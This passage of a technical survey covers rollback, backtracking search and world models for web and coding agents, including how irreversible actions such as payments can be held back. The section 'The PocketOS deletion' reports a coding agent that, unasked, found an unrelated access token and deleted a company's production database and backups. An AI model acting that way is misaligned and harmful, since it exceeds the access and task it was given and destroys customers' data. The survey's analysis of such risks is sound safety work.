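None of these systems can take back a payment or an email. Dong and colleagues note that DeltaBox restores only what is inside its sandbox, and that undoing changes to remote databases requires help from the remote service, such as a compensating action.

Restoring an agent's context can lead it to repeat an action that cannot be undone. Suppose an agent buys a non-refundable $200 ticket at step 12 and then returns to step 8. Its restored history contains no purchase, so it may buy the ticket again. The operator should therefore record external effects outside the checkpoint and show the agent that record after every rollback. The agent needs to know that the customer already has a ticket, not only that the fare is non-refundable.

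Wang and Zheng suggest a future system that holds back external actions until an attempt commits. This would work for an email sent at the end of a task, but not for a flight payment when the next step needs the booking number, because the airline issues that number only after it is paid.

A copy may also share more with the live system than its operator expects. The hosting company Railway sells sandboxes in which agents can save checkpoints of files and fork the sandbox to try several approaches at once. Customers can also connect a sandbox to their existing services and databases, according to Railway's *Changelog #0308* (2026). Three forks connected to the same live database have separate files but share one set of customer records. If one fork deletes a record, restoring that fork's files won't bring the record back.

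Credentials cause the same problem less visibly. A full copy of a machine includes any passwords and access tokens stored on it, so each copy can do whatever those credentials allow, including on outside systems.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations and payments. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's production database, which held live customer data. The next day, the founder, Crane, described what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, Claude Opus 4.6 running in the coding tool Cursor, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, which is used for testing, when it ran into a problem with a credential. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted the company's data.

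The agent searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. It then sent Railway a single request to delete the volume, which held production data, and Railway's system carried it out without a confirmation step. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups, which Railway kept in the same volume.

When asked afterwards to explain itself, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Such explanations are weak evidence of why a model acted, but this one is plausible. The agent also quoted a rule it had received against running destructive Git commands unless the user requested them. That rule did not mention deleting storage, and nothing enforced it.

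Sources differ on which credential the agent used. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, names a key for AWS, Amazon's cloud service. PocketOS and Railway both say it was a Railway token. Crane says PocketOS had created it to add and remove web domains and did not know it could delete volumes. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, adds that the token gave access to everything in the customer's account. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) also describes a long-lived token with access to the whole account, found on a developer's machine.

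The two sides disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a safer token. Crane writes that Railway's tokens had no limits by operation or environment. Abdelwahab replies that customers could restrict a token to one project or environment, but concedes that the token creation process did not make this option clear. A token restricted to staging should have prevented the deletion. However, Abdelwahab does not mention a token that could only manage domains, which is what PocketOS wanted.

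Crane wrote before anyone knew whether the data could be recovered. PocketOS had by then restored a three-month-old backup. Customers were arriving at rental companies to collect cars, but the companies had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the Saturday helping to reconstruct them from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware also reported. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable, and that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site.

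Railway's dashboard already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, but a request sent directly to Railway's programming interface, like the agent's, deleted them at once. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay there too, which would help in a case like this one if someone notices the deletion in time.

Even a perfect checkpoint of the staging environment could not have restored the volume PocketOS lost, because that volume was outside the environment. Restoring the checkpoint would also have restored the file containing the token.

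### Checking that an environment really resets

An operator can find most of these gaps by changing things on purpose and trying to undo them:

1. List everything an attempt could change, including files outside the repository, running programs, databases and services on other machines.
2. Edit a tracked file, install a package, start a program and add a database row. Roll back, and check that all four changes are gone.
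3. Make two copies, change something in one, and look for the change in the other. Include any database that both can reach.
4. Read the agent's context after a rollback. It should contain the lessons from the abandoned attempt and a record of its external effects, but no claims about files or data that no longer exist.
5. Search the copy for passwords, tokens and saved logins, including in files unrelated to the task. For each one, find out the most destructive thing it permits, whatever its intended purpose. Remove it or replace it with one that works only on test systems.
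6. Block all network connections that the task doesn't need, and connect the agent to test versions of email and payment services.
7. Keep backups of production data where none of the agent's credentials can delete them, and restore one to a separate machine to make sure it works.
8. Roll back in the middle of a realistic task and let the agent finish. If it repeats a purchase or message from the abandoned attempt, the reset has left out the record of external effects.

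## Searching a live website by backtracking

An operator can checkpoint its own machines but not an airline's booking system. To go back on a website, an agent can only use the browser's back button, reopen earlier pages by their addresses, or repeat its earlier clicks. Researchers developed tree search for web agents on replica sites, which they could also reset, and much of the later work tries to do without resets.

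### Best-first search, step by step

Koh and colleagues' search treats a website as a tree, where each point is a state of the site and each branch is an action that leads to another state. The search keeps a list of states to look at next, called the frontier, and always takes the one with the highest score.

The scores come from a value function, which estimates how likely a state is to lead to success. Here the function is a prompt to GPT-4o containing the user's request, recent screenshots, the actions so far and the page's address. GPT-4o classifies the task as successful (1 point), not yet successful but on the right track (0.5), or failed (0). The program runs the prompt 20 times and averages the points. If 8 runs return "succeeded", 6 "on track" and 6 "failed", the state scores $(8 + 3)/20 = 0.55$.

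With the default settings, one round of the search works like this:

1. Put the current state in the frontier.
2. Take out the state with the highest score, go to it, and score it with the value function.
3. If it has the best score so far, record it as the best state.
4. Stop if the score reaches a set threshold, which suggests that the task is done, or if the search has now scored 20 states (the search budget, $c$).
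5. If the path to this state is shorter than five (the maximum depth, $d$), ask the model 20 times for a next action and keep the five most common answers (the branching factor, $b$).
6. Carry out each of the five actions and add the resulting states to the frontier. Each gets its parent's score for the time being, because scoring it at once would require more backtracking.
7. Return to step 2.

At the end of the round, the agent goes to the best state and continues from there. In the experiments it could take at most five actions in total.

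The value function can score only a page that the agent has reached, so if one of the five actions is "Pay", the agent has to pay before the search can score that action.

### What the search gained

Search raised GPT-4o's success rate from 18.9% to 26.4% on VisualWebArena, a set of replica sites whose tasks involve images, and from 15.0% to 19.2% on WebArena, another set of replicas with 812 mostly text-based tasks. The improvement did not come from longer runs, since a GPT-4o agent that could take 30 actions without search reached only 19.8% on VisualWebArena.

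Search helped a weaker model more. It raised Llama 3 70B from 7.6% to 16.7% on VisualWebArena, but part of that gain came from using GPT-4o as the judge. With a weaker open model as the judge, Llama reached 13.5%.

Koh and colleagues also varied the settings on 200 of the VisualWebArena tasks:

| Setting | Success |
|---|---|
| No search | 24.5% |
| Budget of 5 states | 32.0% |
| Budget of 20 states, depth 1 | 32.0% |
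| Budget of 20 states, depth 5 (the default) | 37.0% |
| Default, but with one judgement per state instead of 20 | 28.5% |
| Default, but with a judge that always recognises success | 43.5% |

More than half of the gain came from looking one step ahead, by trying five actions and keeping the one that led to the best page. Querying the judge only once removed most of the gain. A judge that never scored a failure as a success still left 56.5% of tasks unsolved. It gave no credit for partial progress, so it could not guide the search towards promising pages, but it would have identified a finished task if the search had reached one.

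An operator could instead run several complete attempts and let the same value function choose among them. The success rate with this method levelled off at 30% after about seven attempts, compared with 37% for the search, a difference of 14 tasks out of 200. When the two methods used about the same amount of computation (five attempts against a budget of five states), the search still did slightly better. Unlike a complete attempt, the search can abandon a bad path early.

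The gain also depended on the length of the task. Success on tasks that take a person four to nine actions rose from 12.7% to 22.2%. On tasks that take ten or more, it rose from 10.2% to 14.9%. Booking a flight probably belongs with the longer tasks, because it includes entering passenger details and paying. An agent limited to five actions cannot finish many of these longer tasks.

### Why the search resets the site

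The search jumps between branches of the tree, so it constantly has to return to states it left earlier. The back button does not undo changes on the server, so an item that the agent put in the basket is still there after it goes back a page. Going back also sometimes loses typed text and the scroll position. The search therefore stores the list of actions that led to each state. To return to a state, it resets the site to its starting point and repeats the whole list.

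In one test, the agent had to add two canned fruits of the same brand to a shop's comparison list. Without search, it added the first, returned to the homepage and lost track of the task. With search, it tried several paths and found one that added both. Some searches of this kind will add a wrong item along the way, and removing it requires a reset that includes the server's records, not just a browser restart. *WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) points out that WebArena and VisualWebArena keep changes to the server from one task to the next, which can distort later results.

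Replaying a path is dangerous on a live site because the site can't be reset between replays. Suppose the receipt, seat map and baggage options on an airline's site can only be reached by paying for a $200 ticket. A search that replays the path for each page pays three times, and the customer owes $600. On a replica, each reset would cancel the previous purchase.

Replaying harmless steps can also go wrong. For example, the recorded action may be a click on the third flight in a list. If another customer has since bought the last seat on the first flight, that flight drops off the list and the replayed click selects a different flight.

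Koh and colleagues acknowledge that real-world use will require restricting the search to avoid destructive actions, meaning those that irreversibly change the site, such as placing an order. They suggest using a classifier to predict which actions are destructive, writing rules by hand where somebody knows the site, or building the restriction into the value function. For the last option to work, the value function would have to give a low score to the checkout page itself, so that the search never tries the buttons on it. A low score for the confirmation page would come too late, because the order would already have been placed.

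A search restricted in this way can find the right flight but can't buy it, so something outside the search has to decide on the purchase.

### Going back by page address

An agent can reopen many pages directly from their addresses. *Branch-and-Browse* (He, Cui and colleagues, 2025) uses this to shorten the replay. Its agent loads the nearest saved address on the path and repeats only the actions after it. It also splits the request into subtasks and records what it has tried on each page, so that it doesn't repeat one branch's mistakes in another. With GPT-4o, it solved 35.8% of WebArena tasks, compared with 23.9% with branching turned off but the page records kept. It solved 32.7% of VisualWebArena tasks.

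All of this was done on replicas. One of the program's time-savers would be risky on a live website. While the agent works on one page, the program follows promising links from other pages in the background. Most links only fetch a page, but if one cancels a booking, the program could cancel the booking before the search had chosen that path.

Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Web Agents with Explicit Rollback Mechanisms*, tested backtracking on live websites. In their method, WebRollback, the model decides after each action whether to continue or go back. If it goes back, it picks the earlier page itself, without using a frontier, and the program loads that page's address. They compared WebRollback with an agent that only moved forward (apart from an ordinary "back" action) and with best-first search of the kind described above. The table gives the share of tasks that GPT-4o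 judged fully complete, averaged over three runs.

| Model and benchmark | Forward only | Best-first search | WebRollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, Mind2Web-Live | 20.9% | 21.2% | 24.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, WebVoyager | 38.1% | 39.8% | 44.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, Mind2Web-Live | 24.5% | 23.8% | 27.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, WebVoyager | 49.6% | 48.0% | 51.9% |

Best-first search made almost no difference here. It earned more partial credit on Mind2Web-Live, but a partly completed task, such as a half-finished booking, is of little use to a customer. WebRollback beat the forward-only agent by two to six points. The reported spread between runs was as large as four points, so the consistent gain across the four rows is better evidence than any single row.

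Zhang and colleagues attribute the weak result to how best-first search moves between pages. A page on the way to the goal often looks no closer to it than the page before. For example, an airline's passenger form may score lower than the list of flights, so the search jumps back to the list. With Llama on Mind2Web-Live, best-first search changed pages about eight times per task, and WebRollback five times. Every jump counted toward a limit of 16 steps.

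Loading an earlier URL does not restore the text in a form or the contents of a shopping basket. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that irreversible changes may make going back impossible in many real cases. *TreeFlex* (2026) also lets the model choose where to continue, but from saved states of the kind an operator can create on its own systems.

### Postponing the purchase

*WebOperator* describes a search that accounts for irreversible actions. It scores actions before carrying them out, so it never makes a wrong click that scores badly. The model turns the request into a checklist of milestones, then judges how far each candidate action would advance them.

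To return to an earlier page, the search jumps to the nearest stable address and replays the remaining steps. An address counts as stable if it differs from the previous page's and the page looks the same after a refresh. On a live site, an operator should exempt any page that follows a submitted form from this test, because refreshing it can send the form again. The search replays the steps in a second browser tab. Before each step, it checks that the button or link it is about to use still exists and has the same label, state and surroundings as before. If anything differs, it closes the second tab and gives up that path, leaving the original tab unchanged.

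The comparison covers only what the page shows, so the replay continues if the basket has changed on the server but the page doesn't display it.

The search tries safe actions before those its rules flag as destructive. If the browser's requests confirm that an action it took was destructive, the search discards all earlier pages and makes the current page the new root of the tree. It does this because the earlier pages may no longer match the server, and replaying a path that includes a payment would repeat the payment.

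In a hypothetical ticket purchase, a logged-in customer with a saved card wants an evening flight with a checked bag. Each flight's page has a "Pay" button, and the tickets are non-refundable. The scores are invented.

1. On the results page, the model proposes opening the 18:00 flight (0.7) and the 20:00 flight (0.6). Both are links, so they count as safe, and the search opens the 18:00 flight.
2. The fare doesn't include a bag. The model proposes "Pay" anyway (0.2). The rules flag it as destructive, so it waits in the frontier while the search turns to the 20:00 flight.
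3. The program opens a second tab, loads the results page from its address and compares it with the stored copy. The link to the 20:00 flight is still there, so it follows the link and closes the old tab. If the listing had changed too much, it would have dropped this flight.
4. This fare includes a bag. Three differently worded prompts each propose an action. Two propose "Pay" (0.45 each) and one proposes opening the fare conditions (0.5). The program merges identical proposals and adds their scores, so "Pay" now has 0.9.
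5. The agent clicks "Pay", and the confirmation page becomes the new root.

Opening the fare conditions was a safe action, so the search should have done it before paying. But in the published pseudocode, the search stops putting safe actions first and chooses by score if the frontier is over its size limit or contains more than one destructive action. After step 4, the frontier contained two "Pay" buttons, one for each flight. The button for the unwanted 18:00 flight therefore helped bring forward the purchase of the other ticket.

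If the conditions would have shown that the ticket was for the wrong date, the customer has lost $200. Making the confirmation page the new root improves on resetting and repeating because it prevents replay from accidentally making a second payment. But the search still makes the first payment without checking with the customer. An operator who wants to use this search on a live site should remove the exception and have the browser hold every payment until a person or a separate check approves it.

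### Where WebOperator's score comes from

With GPT-4o, *WebOperator* reports a 54.6% success rate on WebArena, far above the 19.2% of Koh and colleagues and the 35.8% of He and colleagues with versions of the same model. Success rose with the number of steps allowed, from 24.4% with 5 steps to 42.7% with 10 and 54.6% with 20. Most of the lead over earlier systems has little to do with backtracking. The paper adds the system's parts one at a time on a subset of 155 tasks. The counts below are calculated from its percentages.

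| Version | Tasks solved | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, one proposal per step | 74 | 47.74% |
| With checks that remove invalid actions | 83 | 53.55% |
| With several varied proposals, merged | 85 | 54.84% |
| With simple tree search | 80 | 51.61% |
| With destructive-action handling and stable addresses | 80 | 51.61% |
| With the rules for choosing the next action | 91 | 58.71% |
| With replay in a second tab | 93 | 60.00% |

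The basic agent solved almost half of the tasks. Filtering out impossible actions, such as clicks on disabled buttons, produced a large part of the nine-task gain in the second row. The full system also uses examples of successful actions that other researchers had recorded on the same replica sites, but an agent on an unfamiliar airline's site would have no such examples.

With simple tree search added, the agent solved five fewer tasks. Adding destructive-action handling and stable addresses together left the total unchanged, but the agent solved four more tasks on the forum site and four fewer on the map site. The map site is read-only, so it has no destructive actions to handle. Either the stable addresses lowered the score there or the results can vary by four tasks through chance alone.

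The 11 tasks gained in the next row came from the rules for choosing the next action, which include putting safe actions first. The same rules delay stopping to report an answer. An agent that searches longer may find more correct answers even if it never encounters a destructive action, so putting safe actions first may not explain the whole gain.

With replay in a second tab, the agent completed two more tasks overall. It completed two more on the forum site, two more on the store-management site and two fewer on the shopping site. This difference is too small to show that the method helps.

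The paper emphasises the full system's 13-task gain over simple tree search. For an operator deciding whether to use backtracking, the relevant comparison is with the best version that doesn't backtrack, which the full system beats by eight tasks, or 5.2 percentage points. If the two results were independent samples, the standard error of the difference would be about 5.6 points. Both versions ran on the same tasks, so the true uncertainty is probably smaller, but the gain could still be due to chance.

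The agent backtracked at least once in about 40% of its successful runs on the full benchmark. The ablation suggests that it would have solved many of these tasks anyway, since the version without backtracking did nearly as well, although the paper presents them as tasks that needed backtracking.

None of these figures measures harm. An agent that bought the wrong item and one that gave up both count as failures, so destructive-action handling could prevent many bad purchases without raising the score. Measuring harm would require counting the unwanted changes each version left behind.

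In a small test on live sites, WebOperator solved 63.6% of 129 tasks, while AgentOccam, an agent without tree search, solved 48.8%. The two agents differ in many other ways, so the result is weak evidence about backtracking. The paper warns that on pages that change constantly, the comparison in the second tab may fail every time, in which case the agent only moves forward, like one with no search.

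### Whether current models still need it

Most of these results come from GPT-4o or models of similar strength. Newer models do better without any tree search. *WebChallenger* (2026) reports 68.7% for GPT-5 on 165 WebArena tasks, above the 60.0% that WebOperator reached with GPT-4o on a slightly different subset. The components it tests are combined actions (such as filling in a whole form at once), a step that picks out the relevant parts of a page, and a memory of the site. Replacing GPT-5 with GPT-4o-mini in the same system lowered the score by 22 points, about four times the gain from backtracking in WebOperator's ablation.

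GPT 6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 share the top score, 62.3%, on the newer benchmark from Kerboua and colleagues. The benchmark has 300 tasks on 20 replica applications, including a flight search site. It is harder than WebArena, so scores on the two are not comparable. The models worked in ordinary coding agents (Codex and Claude Code) connected to a browser, with up to 50 browser actions per task and no added tree search. The best agent solved 15 of the 26 travel tasks.

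The software around the model also made a large difference. On tasks that needed only text and images, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 26.2% in a simple observe-and-act loop and 47.5% in the coding agent OpenCode. Better ways of recovering from mistakes might also raise the success rate, but this comparison doesn't show that tree search would.

*Plan-MCTS* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of search with a newer model. It compares searching over single actions, such as clicks, with searching over short plans, such as "filter the results by price". On WebArena, GPT-5-mini solved 45.5% of tasks with a search over actions and 55.3% with the best search over plans. More computation hardly improved the action search but kept improving the plan search. The main comparison doesn't include GPT-5-mini without search, so it doesn't show whether either kind of search is better than none.

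Searching over plans also took 28% to 40% fewer actions on the site than the matching search over actions, which would matter on a live site. But the method still carries out each plan to judge it, so an agent testing the plan "book the cheapest flight" would pay for the flight before it got a score.

Backtracking should be more useful where the agent can return exactly to an earlier state. Zhuang and colleagues' system does this by restoring the agent's context and environment together, while keeping a memory of earlier attempts. A browser on somebody else's site can't restore the server's state, so results from such systems may not carry over to live websites.

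An operator can find out whether backtracking helps its own agent by running the same model on the same tasks with and without it, on a practice copy of the site. Both versions should get the same amount of computation, and the operator should count unwanted purchases as well as successes. Each task should start from a fresh copy of the site, as in the benchmark from Kerboua and colleagues, so that changes made in one run don't affect the next.

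## Predicting what an action will do before taking it

An agent that uses tree search has to click "Pay" before it can score the page that follows. An agent with a world model, which predicts the state an action would produce, can score the prediction without clicking. The site never receives the actions that the agent imagines and rejects, so there is nothing to undo. But the agent still carries out the action it picks, and it bases that choice on a guess about how the site works.

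### Scoring an imagined page

Gu and colleagues built a system of this kind, called WebDreamer, from language models and prompts. It repeats these steps:

1. The model looks at the current page and proposes several actions.
2. A second prompt removes proposals that are clearly irrelevant to the task.
3. For each remaining action, the world model describes in words what would change on the page.
4. If the operator wants to look further ahead, the model imagines a next action on the predicted page, and the world model describes the result of that too.
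5. GPT-4o scores each imagined sequence on the same scale as in tree search (1 for success, 0.5 for on track, 0 for failure). The system imagines several sequences per action and averages their scores.
6. The agent carries out the action with the highest average, looks at the real page that results, and starts again.

As a formula, the chosen action is

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}'_t} \text{score}(\text{sim}(o_t, a))$$

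where $o_t$ is the current page, $\mathcal{A}'_t$ is the set of proposals left after step 2, and $\text{sim}$ produces the imagined sequence.

Take again the customer with a saved card who wants an evening flight with a checked bag. This time, the page for a non-refundable $200 ticket has two buttons, "Add a bag" and "Continue". The world model imagines each click three times, with these made-up results:

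| Button | Predicted result | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Add a bag" | The bag appears in the order and the total rises (three times) | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "Continue" | The site charges the card for a ticket without a bag (twice), or opens a review page (once) | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.17 |

The agent adds the bag. A tree search that tried both buttons would have bought the wrong ticket.

The same scoring can also make an agent pay too early. Suppose the bag is in the order, and "Continue" leads to the right ticket in six of ten imagined results and to a ticket for the wrong date in the other four. "Continue" then scores 0.6. Opening the fare conditions to check the date can't complete the task, so it scores at most 0.5, and the agent pays. If the predictions reflect the real odds, the agent has a 40% chance of wasting $200 when a check would have taken seconds. The formula has no term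 for how bad a mistake would be, so an operator has to add one or hold purchases with a mechanism outside the planner.

### What WebDreamer gained

Gu and colleagues compared WebDreamer with a reactive agent, which chooses each action from the current page without looking ahead. They also varied the model that made the predictions.

| Agent | VisualWebArena (233 tasks) | Online-Mind2Web (100 tasks) | Mind2Web-Live (104 tasks) |
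|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive | 17.6% | 26.0% | 20.2% |
| WebDreamer, predictions by GPT-4o | 23.6% | 37.0% | 25.0% |
| WebDreamer, predictions by Qwen2-VL-7B | 17.2% | 31.0% | 19.2% |
| WebDreamer, predictions by Dreamer-7B | 21.9% | 35.0% | 24.0% |
| Tree search with real actions | 26.2% | – | – |

On the replica sites of VisualWebArena, WebDreamer with GPT-4o solved about 14 more tasks than the reactive agent and six fewer than tree search. It was several times faster than tree search and averaged 4 to 5 real actions per task on each site, compared with 10 to 14 for tree search. The other two benchmarks use live websites, so they have no tree-search result. The gain of 11 percentage points on Online-Mind2Web is the largest of the three, but an automatic judge decided which tasks had succeeded, and its verdicts match people's only about 85% of the time.

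Some of the gain could come from choosing among several proposals. To test this, Gu and colleagues removed the predictions and had the scoring model rate each proposed action directly. On shopping tasks, this did slightly better than the reactive agent but much worse than the full system. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) reports a similar comparison on WebArena-Lite, a smaller version of WebArena. A GPT-4o agent solved 13.9% of tasks on its own, 21.8% when it ranked five proposals, and 28.5% when it also read a predicted result for each. Ranking alone accounted for slightly more than half of that gain.

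All these figures come from agents that used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reran WebDreamer with the newer Qwen3-VL-Plus and found smaller gains. WebDreamer and the reactive agent both scored 22.7% on VisualWebArena, while on Online-Mind2Web WebDreamer scored 14.7% and the reactive agent 12.7%.

In *WebWorld*, Xiao, Tu and colleagues (2026) trained a world model on more than a million recorded sequences of web actions. They tested it on MiniWoB, a set of short web exercises, where a GPT-4o agent scored 64.3% without looking ahead. With the world model's predictions, it scored 65.5% with GPT-4o as the judge and 67.5% with GPT-5. The standard error of the agent's score was about 1.9 points, so the 1.2-point gain with GPT-4o as the judge could easily be chance. They conclude that world models are more useful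 for producing training data.

### Why looking further ahead helped less

WebDreamer did best when it simulated only one step ahead. At two and three steps it still beat the reactive agent, but by less. Gu and colleagues found that the model tended to generate convenient next actions that the predicted page did not offer. For example, it might predict a list of flights and then simulate using a date filter that the list doesn't have. After a few such steps, every sequence seemed to lead towards success, and the scores no longer separated good first actions from bad ones.

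Looking two steps ahead may not fix the problem with the fare conditions. The agent can simulate reading them and then buying the ticket, which also completes the task, but the world model doesn't have the text of the conditions, so it has to guess. If the guess suits the customer, reading the real conditions looks like a wasted step.

### Training a model to predict

GPT-4o is expensive to run for every proposal, so Gu and colleagues trained a small model, Dreamer-7B, to make the predictions. A program visited websites and clicked, typed and hovered more or less at random. A larger model then compared the screenshots from before and after each action and described what had changed, which produced 3.1 million training examples.

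Training raised the small model's results by four to five points on each benchmark, to within two points of GPT-4o's. Another 25,000 examples from each of the three VisualWebArena sites raised its score on that benchmark from 21.9% to 23.2%. However, a program that clicks at random presumably completes few purchases, so Dreamer-7B may have learned little about what happens after an agent clicks a payment button.

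*Web Agents with World Models* describes a model trained on the replica sites themselves. Most of a page stays the same after a click, so the training examples cover only the differences. A program matches the elements of the two pages and lists what the action added, deleted or updated, and a language model turns the list into a short description. On 200 WebArena tasks, an agent using GPT-4o-mini had these success rates:

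| Predictions given to the scoring model | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 18.0% |
| Descriptions by an untrained model | 17.5% |
| The whole next page, by a trained model | 14.5% |
| Only the changes, by a trained model | 22.0% |

The agent did worse with poor predictions than with none. On the full benchmark, the method raised a GPT-4o agent's score from 12.8% to 16.6%, a slightly smaller gain than tree search had produced. With GPT-4o-mini, the gain was smallest on the shopping site (18.8% to 19.3%). The paper suggests that a shop is hard to predict because its products and search results vary so much, and an airline's site would have the same difficulty.

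### How accurate the predictions are

The same paper tested whether four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could predict what an action would do. Each model received a page, an action and two possible next pages, one real and one similar. The models picked the real one about 55% of the time on average, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

In a manual check of 50 wrong predictions from the trained model, 42% described things that would not be on the page, such as products the shop didn't sell. Another 26% were wrong about how part of the page worked. For example, the model predicted that a search would succeed although the agent had not deleted the old text from the search box. A further 24% were true but too vague to be useful.

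*Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* uses a stricter test. A judge reads only the prediction, then chooses between the real next page and a page that resulted from a different action. With GPT-4o's predictions, the judge chose correctly 49% of the time, no better than chance. The judge was right 75% of the time with Dreamer-7B's predictions and 81% with those of a model trained specifically for this test. GPT-4o's predictions still helped WebDreamer, so choosing an action may not require this much precision.

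Newer models predict the effects of actions better. Xiao and colleagues had a judge score how well predicted pages reflected the effect of an action. Claude Opus 4.1 scored about 71 out of 100, and GPT-4o scored about 60.

### When every proposal is bad

WebDreamer's formula always returns an action, so if all five purchases proposed are wrong, the agent makes the one with the highest score. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes how a world model can also screen or rewrite actions the agent has proposed.

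Shen and colleagues combine both uses in a system called WAC. If the agent seems to need help, the world model first advises it on what to do next. The world model then predicts the result of each action the agent proposes, and a judge model scores the predictions and explains its scores. If no action reaches a set threshold, the agent receives the explanations and proposes new actions.

WAC solved 24.5% of VisualWebArena tasks and 16.0% of Online-Mind2Web tasks, compared with 22.7% and 14.7% for WebDreamer. Each gain is about four tasks. In a test that added the parts one at a time on 56 tasks from the classifieds site, the reactive agent solved 17, WebDreamer 18, WebDreamer with rewriting 19, and the full system 20. One extra task per part is very weak evidence that each part helps. With a different model, GLM-4.5v, the reactive agent solved 12 of the same tasks, WebDreamer 19 and WAC 21,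 so most of WAC's gain over the reactive agent with that model came from WebDreamer's kind of prediction.

After a set number of rewrites, WAC carries out the highest-scoring action even if every score is below the threshold, which is a problem when the action is a purchase. An operator who wants to use WAC on a live site should make it stop instead of acting.

### Simulating a whole plan

*MCP-Cosmos* (Ganapavarapu and Patel, 2026) goes further by having the agent plan a complete series of tool calls in simulation before it makes any real ones. The paper tests this on 24 tasks that require tools from two or three servers. The overall score combines task completion, choice of tools and planning. "Task fulfilment" measures how much of the request the agent met. For each planning model, the table compares the reactive agent with the simulation setup that had the highest overall score.

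| Planning model | Method | Overall score | Task fulfilment | Real calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Reactive | 36.1 | 46.8 | 7.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Simulated plan | 44.8 | 32.8 | 2.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Reactive | 56.6 | 66.6 | 29.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Simulated plan | 52.1 | 41.8 | 7.1 |

Making fewer real calls is safer when each one might do damage, but these agents also did less of what the user asked. The reactive agent could respond to each real result, while the simulated plan was final before the first one arrived because the tests left out an optional step for revising it. An agent that booked flights this way would decide what to buy before seeing a live price. Ganapavarapu and Patel leave tools that write or destroy data to future work, so their results don't show whether simulation prevents harm.

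### Agents that had a perfect simulator

Better predictions may not be enough, because the agent also has to use them well. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving nine models an exact clone of the environment. Before each move in the real environment, a model could try an action in the clone and see what would happen.

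Six of the nine did worse with the clone, by four to eight percentage points on average. One stayed the same, GPT-5 gained one point and GPT-5-mini gained two. Five of the models used the clone in fewer than 28% of tasks. Llama 4 Maverick used it in 99.6% of tasks, but its success rate still fell from 35% to 27%. When the instructions required models to simulate before acting, average performance fell even further. A common failure was to keep simulating and replanning without getting closer to the goal.

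The models crossed a frozen lake on a grid, solved box-pushing puzzles, found their way through rooms and moved objects with a robot arm. None of the tasks involved a website. The study also included questions about images, for which a video generator replaced the exact clone. On these questions, most models almost never used the simulator, and access to it made little difference to their accuracy.

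The results therefore don't show that WebDreamer's approach fails on websites. WebDreamer also leaves less to the agent's judgement. A program runs the predictions at every step, a separate prompt scores them, and the program picks the action with the highest score. Qian and colleagues let the agent decide when to simulate and how to interpret the result, but they recommend something closer to WebDreamer, in which the agent simulates several possibilities and compares them rather than using the simulator to confirm one guess.

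A small test in *Web Agents with World Models* suggests that accurate predictions can help on the web. GPT-4o had to pick the right action from ten. It succeeded 53% of the time when it saw only the current page. When it could also read the real page that each action led to, it succeeded 73% of the time, so even perfect predictions of the next page would not have prevented every mistake.

### Which mistakes a prediction can catch

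A world model can base its prediction on the contents of the page and what it has learned from similar sites. If the page includes a notice that the site will charge the saved card, or if "Continue" usually completes an order at this point, the model will probably predict the purchase. It has no access to the airline's database or to rules that run only on the server.

*World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a test environment full of such rules, built on ServiceNow, a platform that companies use to manage equipment, staff requests and other records. In one example, an agent assigns two pieces of equipment to an employee whose security clearance is high enough for both. The first assignment triggers a hidden rule that lowers the clearance of anyone with more than three items. A second rule then takes away equipment that the employee is no longer cleared to hold. The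 agent receives only messages saying that its calls succeeded.

Gupta and colleagues found that leading models consistently failed to predict such chains of effects. Showing agents a log of every database change after each action raised task success by up to seven times. But a log only helps after the first mistake, and operators usually can't get one when their agent works on somebody else's website.

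For the ticket agent, the division looks roughly like this:

| Mistake | Can a prediction catch it? |
|---|---|
| "Continue" completes the purchase | Often, if the page gives enough clues |
| The ticket doesn't include the bag | Often, if the page lists what the fare includes |
| The agent has misunderstood "next Friday" | Rarely, because the scoring model may misread the request in the same way |
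| The price has changed since the page loaded | No, the agent has to check the price again just before paying |
| The airline cancels an earlier booking in the same name | No, unless somebody has told the model about the rule |
| A payment that timed out had already gone through | No, the agent has to look up the order |

Even the first two rows depend on an unbiased prediction. Xiao and colleagues report that their world model tends to predict overly optimistic results that suit the agent's action. If the agent clicks "Pay" to buy Friday's flight, such a model may predict a confirmation for Friday even though the order says Thursday. WebDreamer's prediction prompt contains the page and the action but not the customer's request. Leaving out the request may reduce this bias, but nobody has tested whether it does.

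An operator can also use predictions as warnings. If any of several predicted results includes a charge, a sent message or a deletion, the program can hold the click for a further check. Averaging the scores, as WebDreamer does, would let several harmless predictions outweigh the one that includes a charge. None of these studies counted how many unwanted purchases their predictions prevented. The operator would have to measure this on a practice copy, by recording each prediction and looking for clicks that changed the server's records without a warning.

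## Sampling several proposals and carrying out one

An agent can sample several candidate actions at each step without a reset, a practice copy or a world model, because the actions it discards never reach the website.

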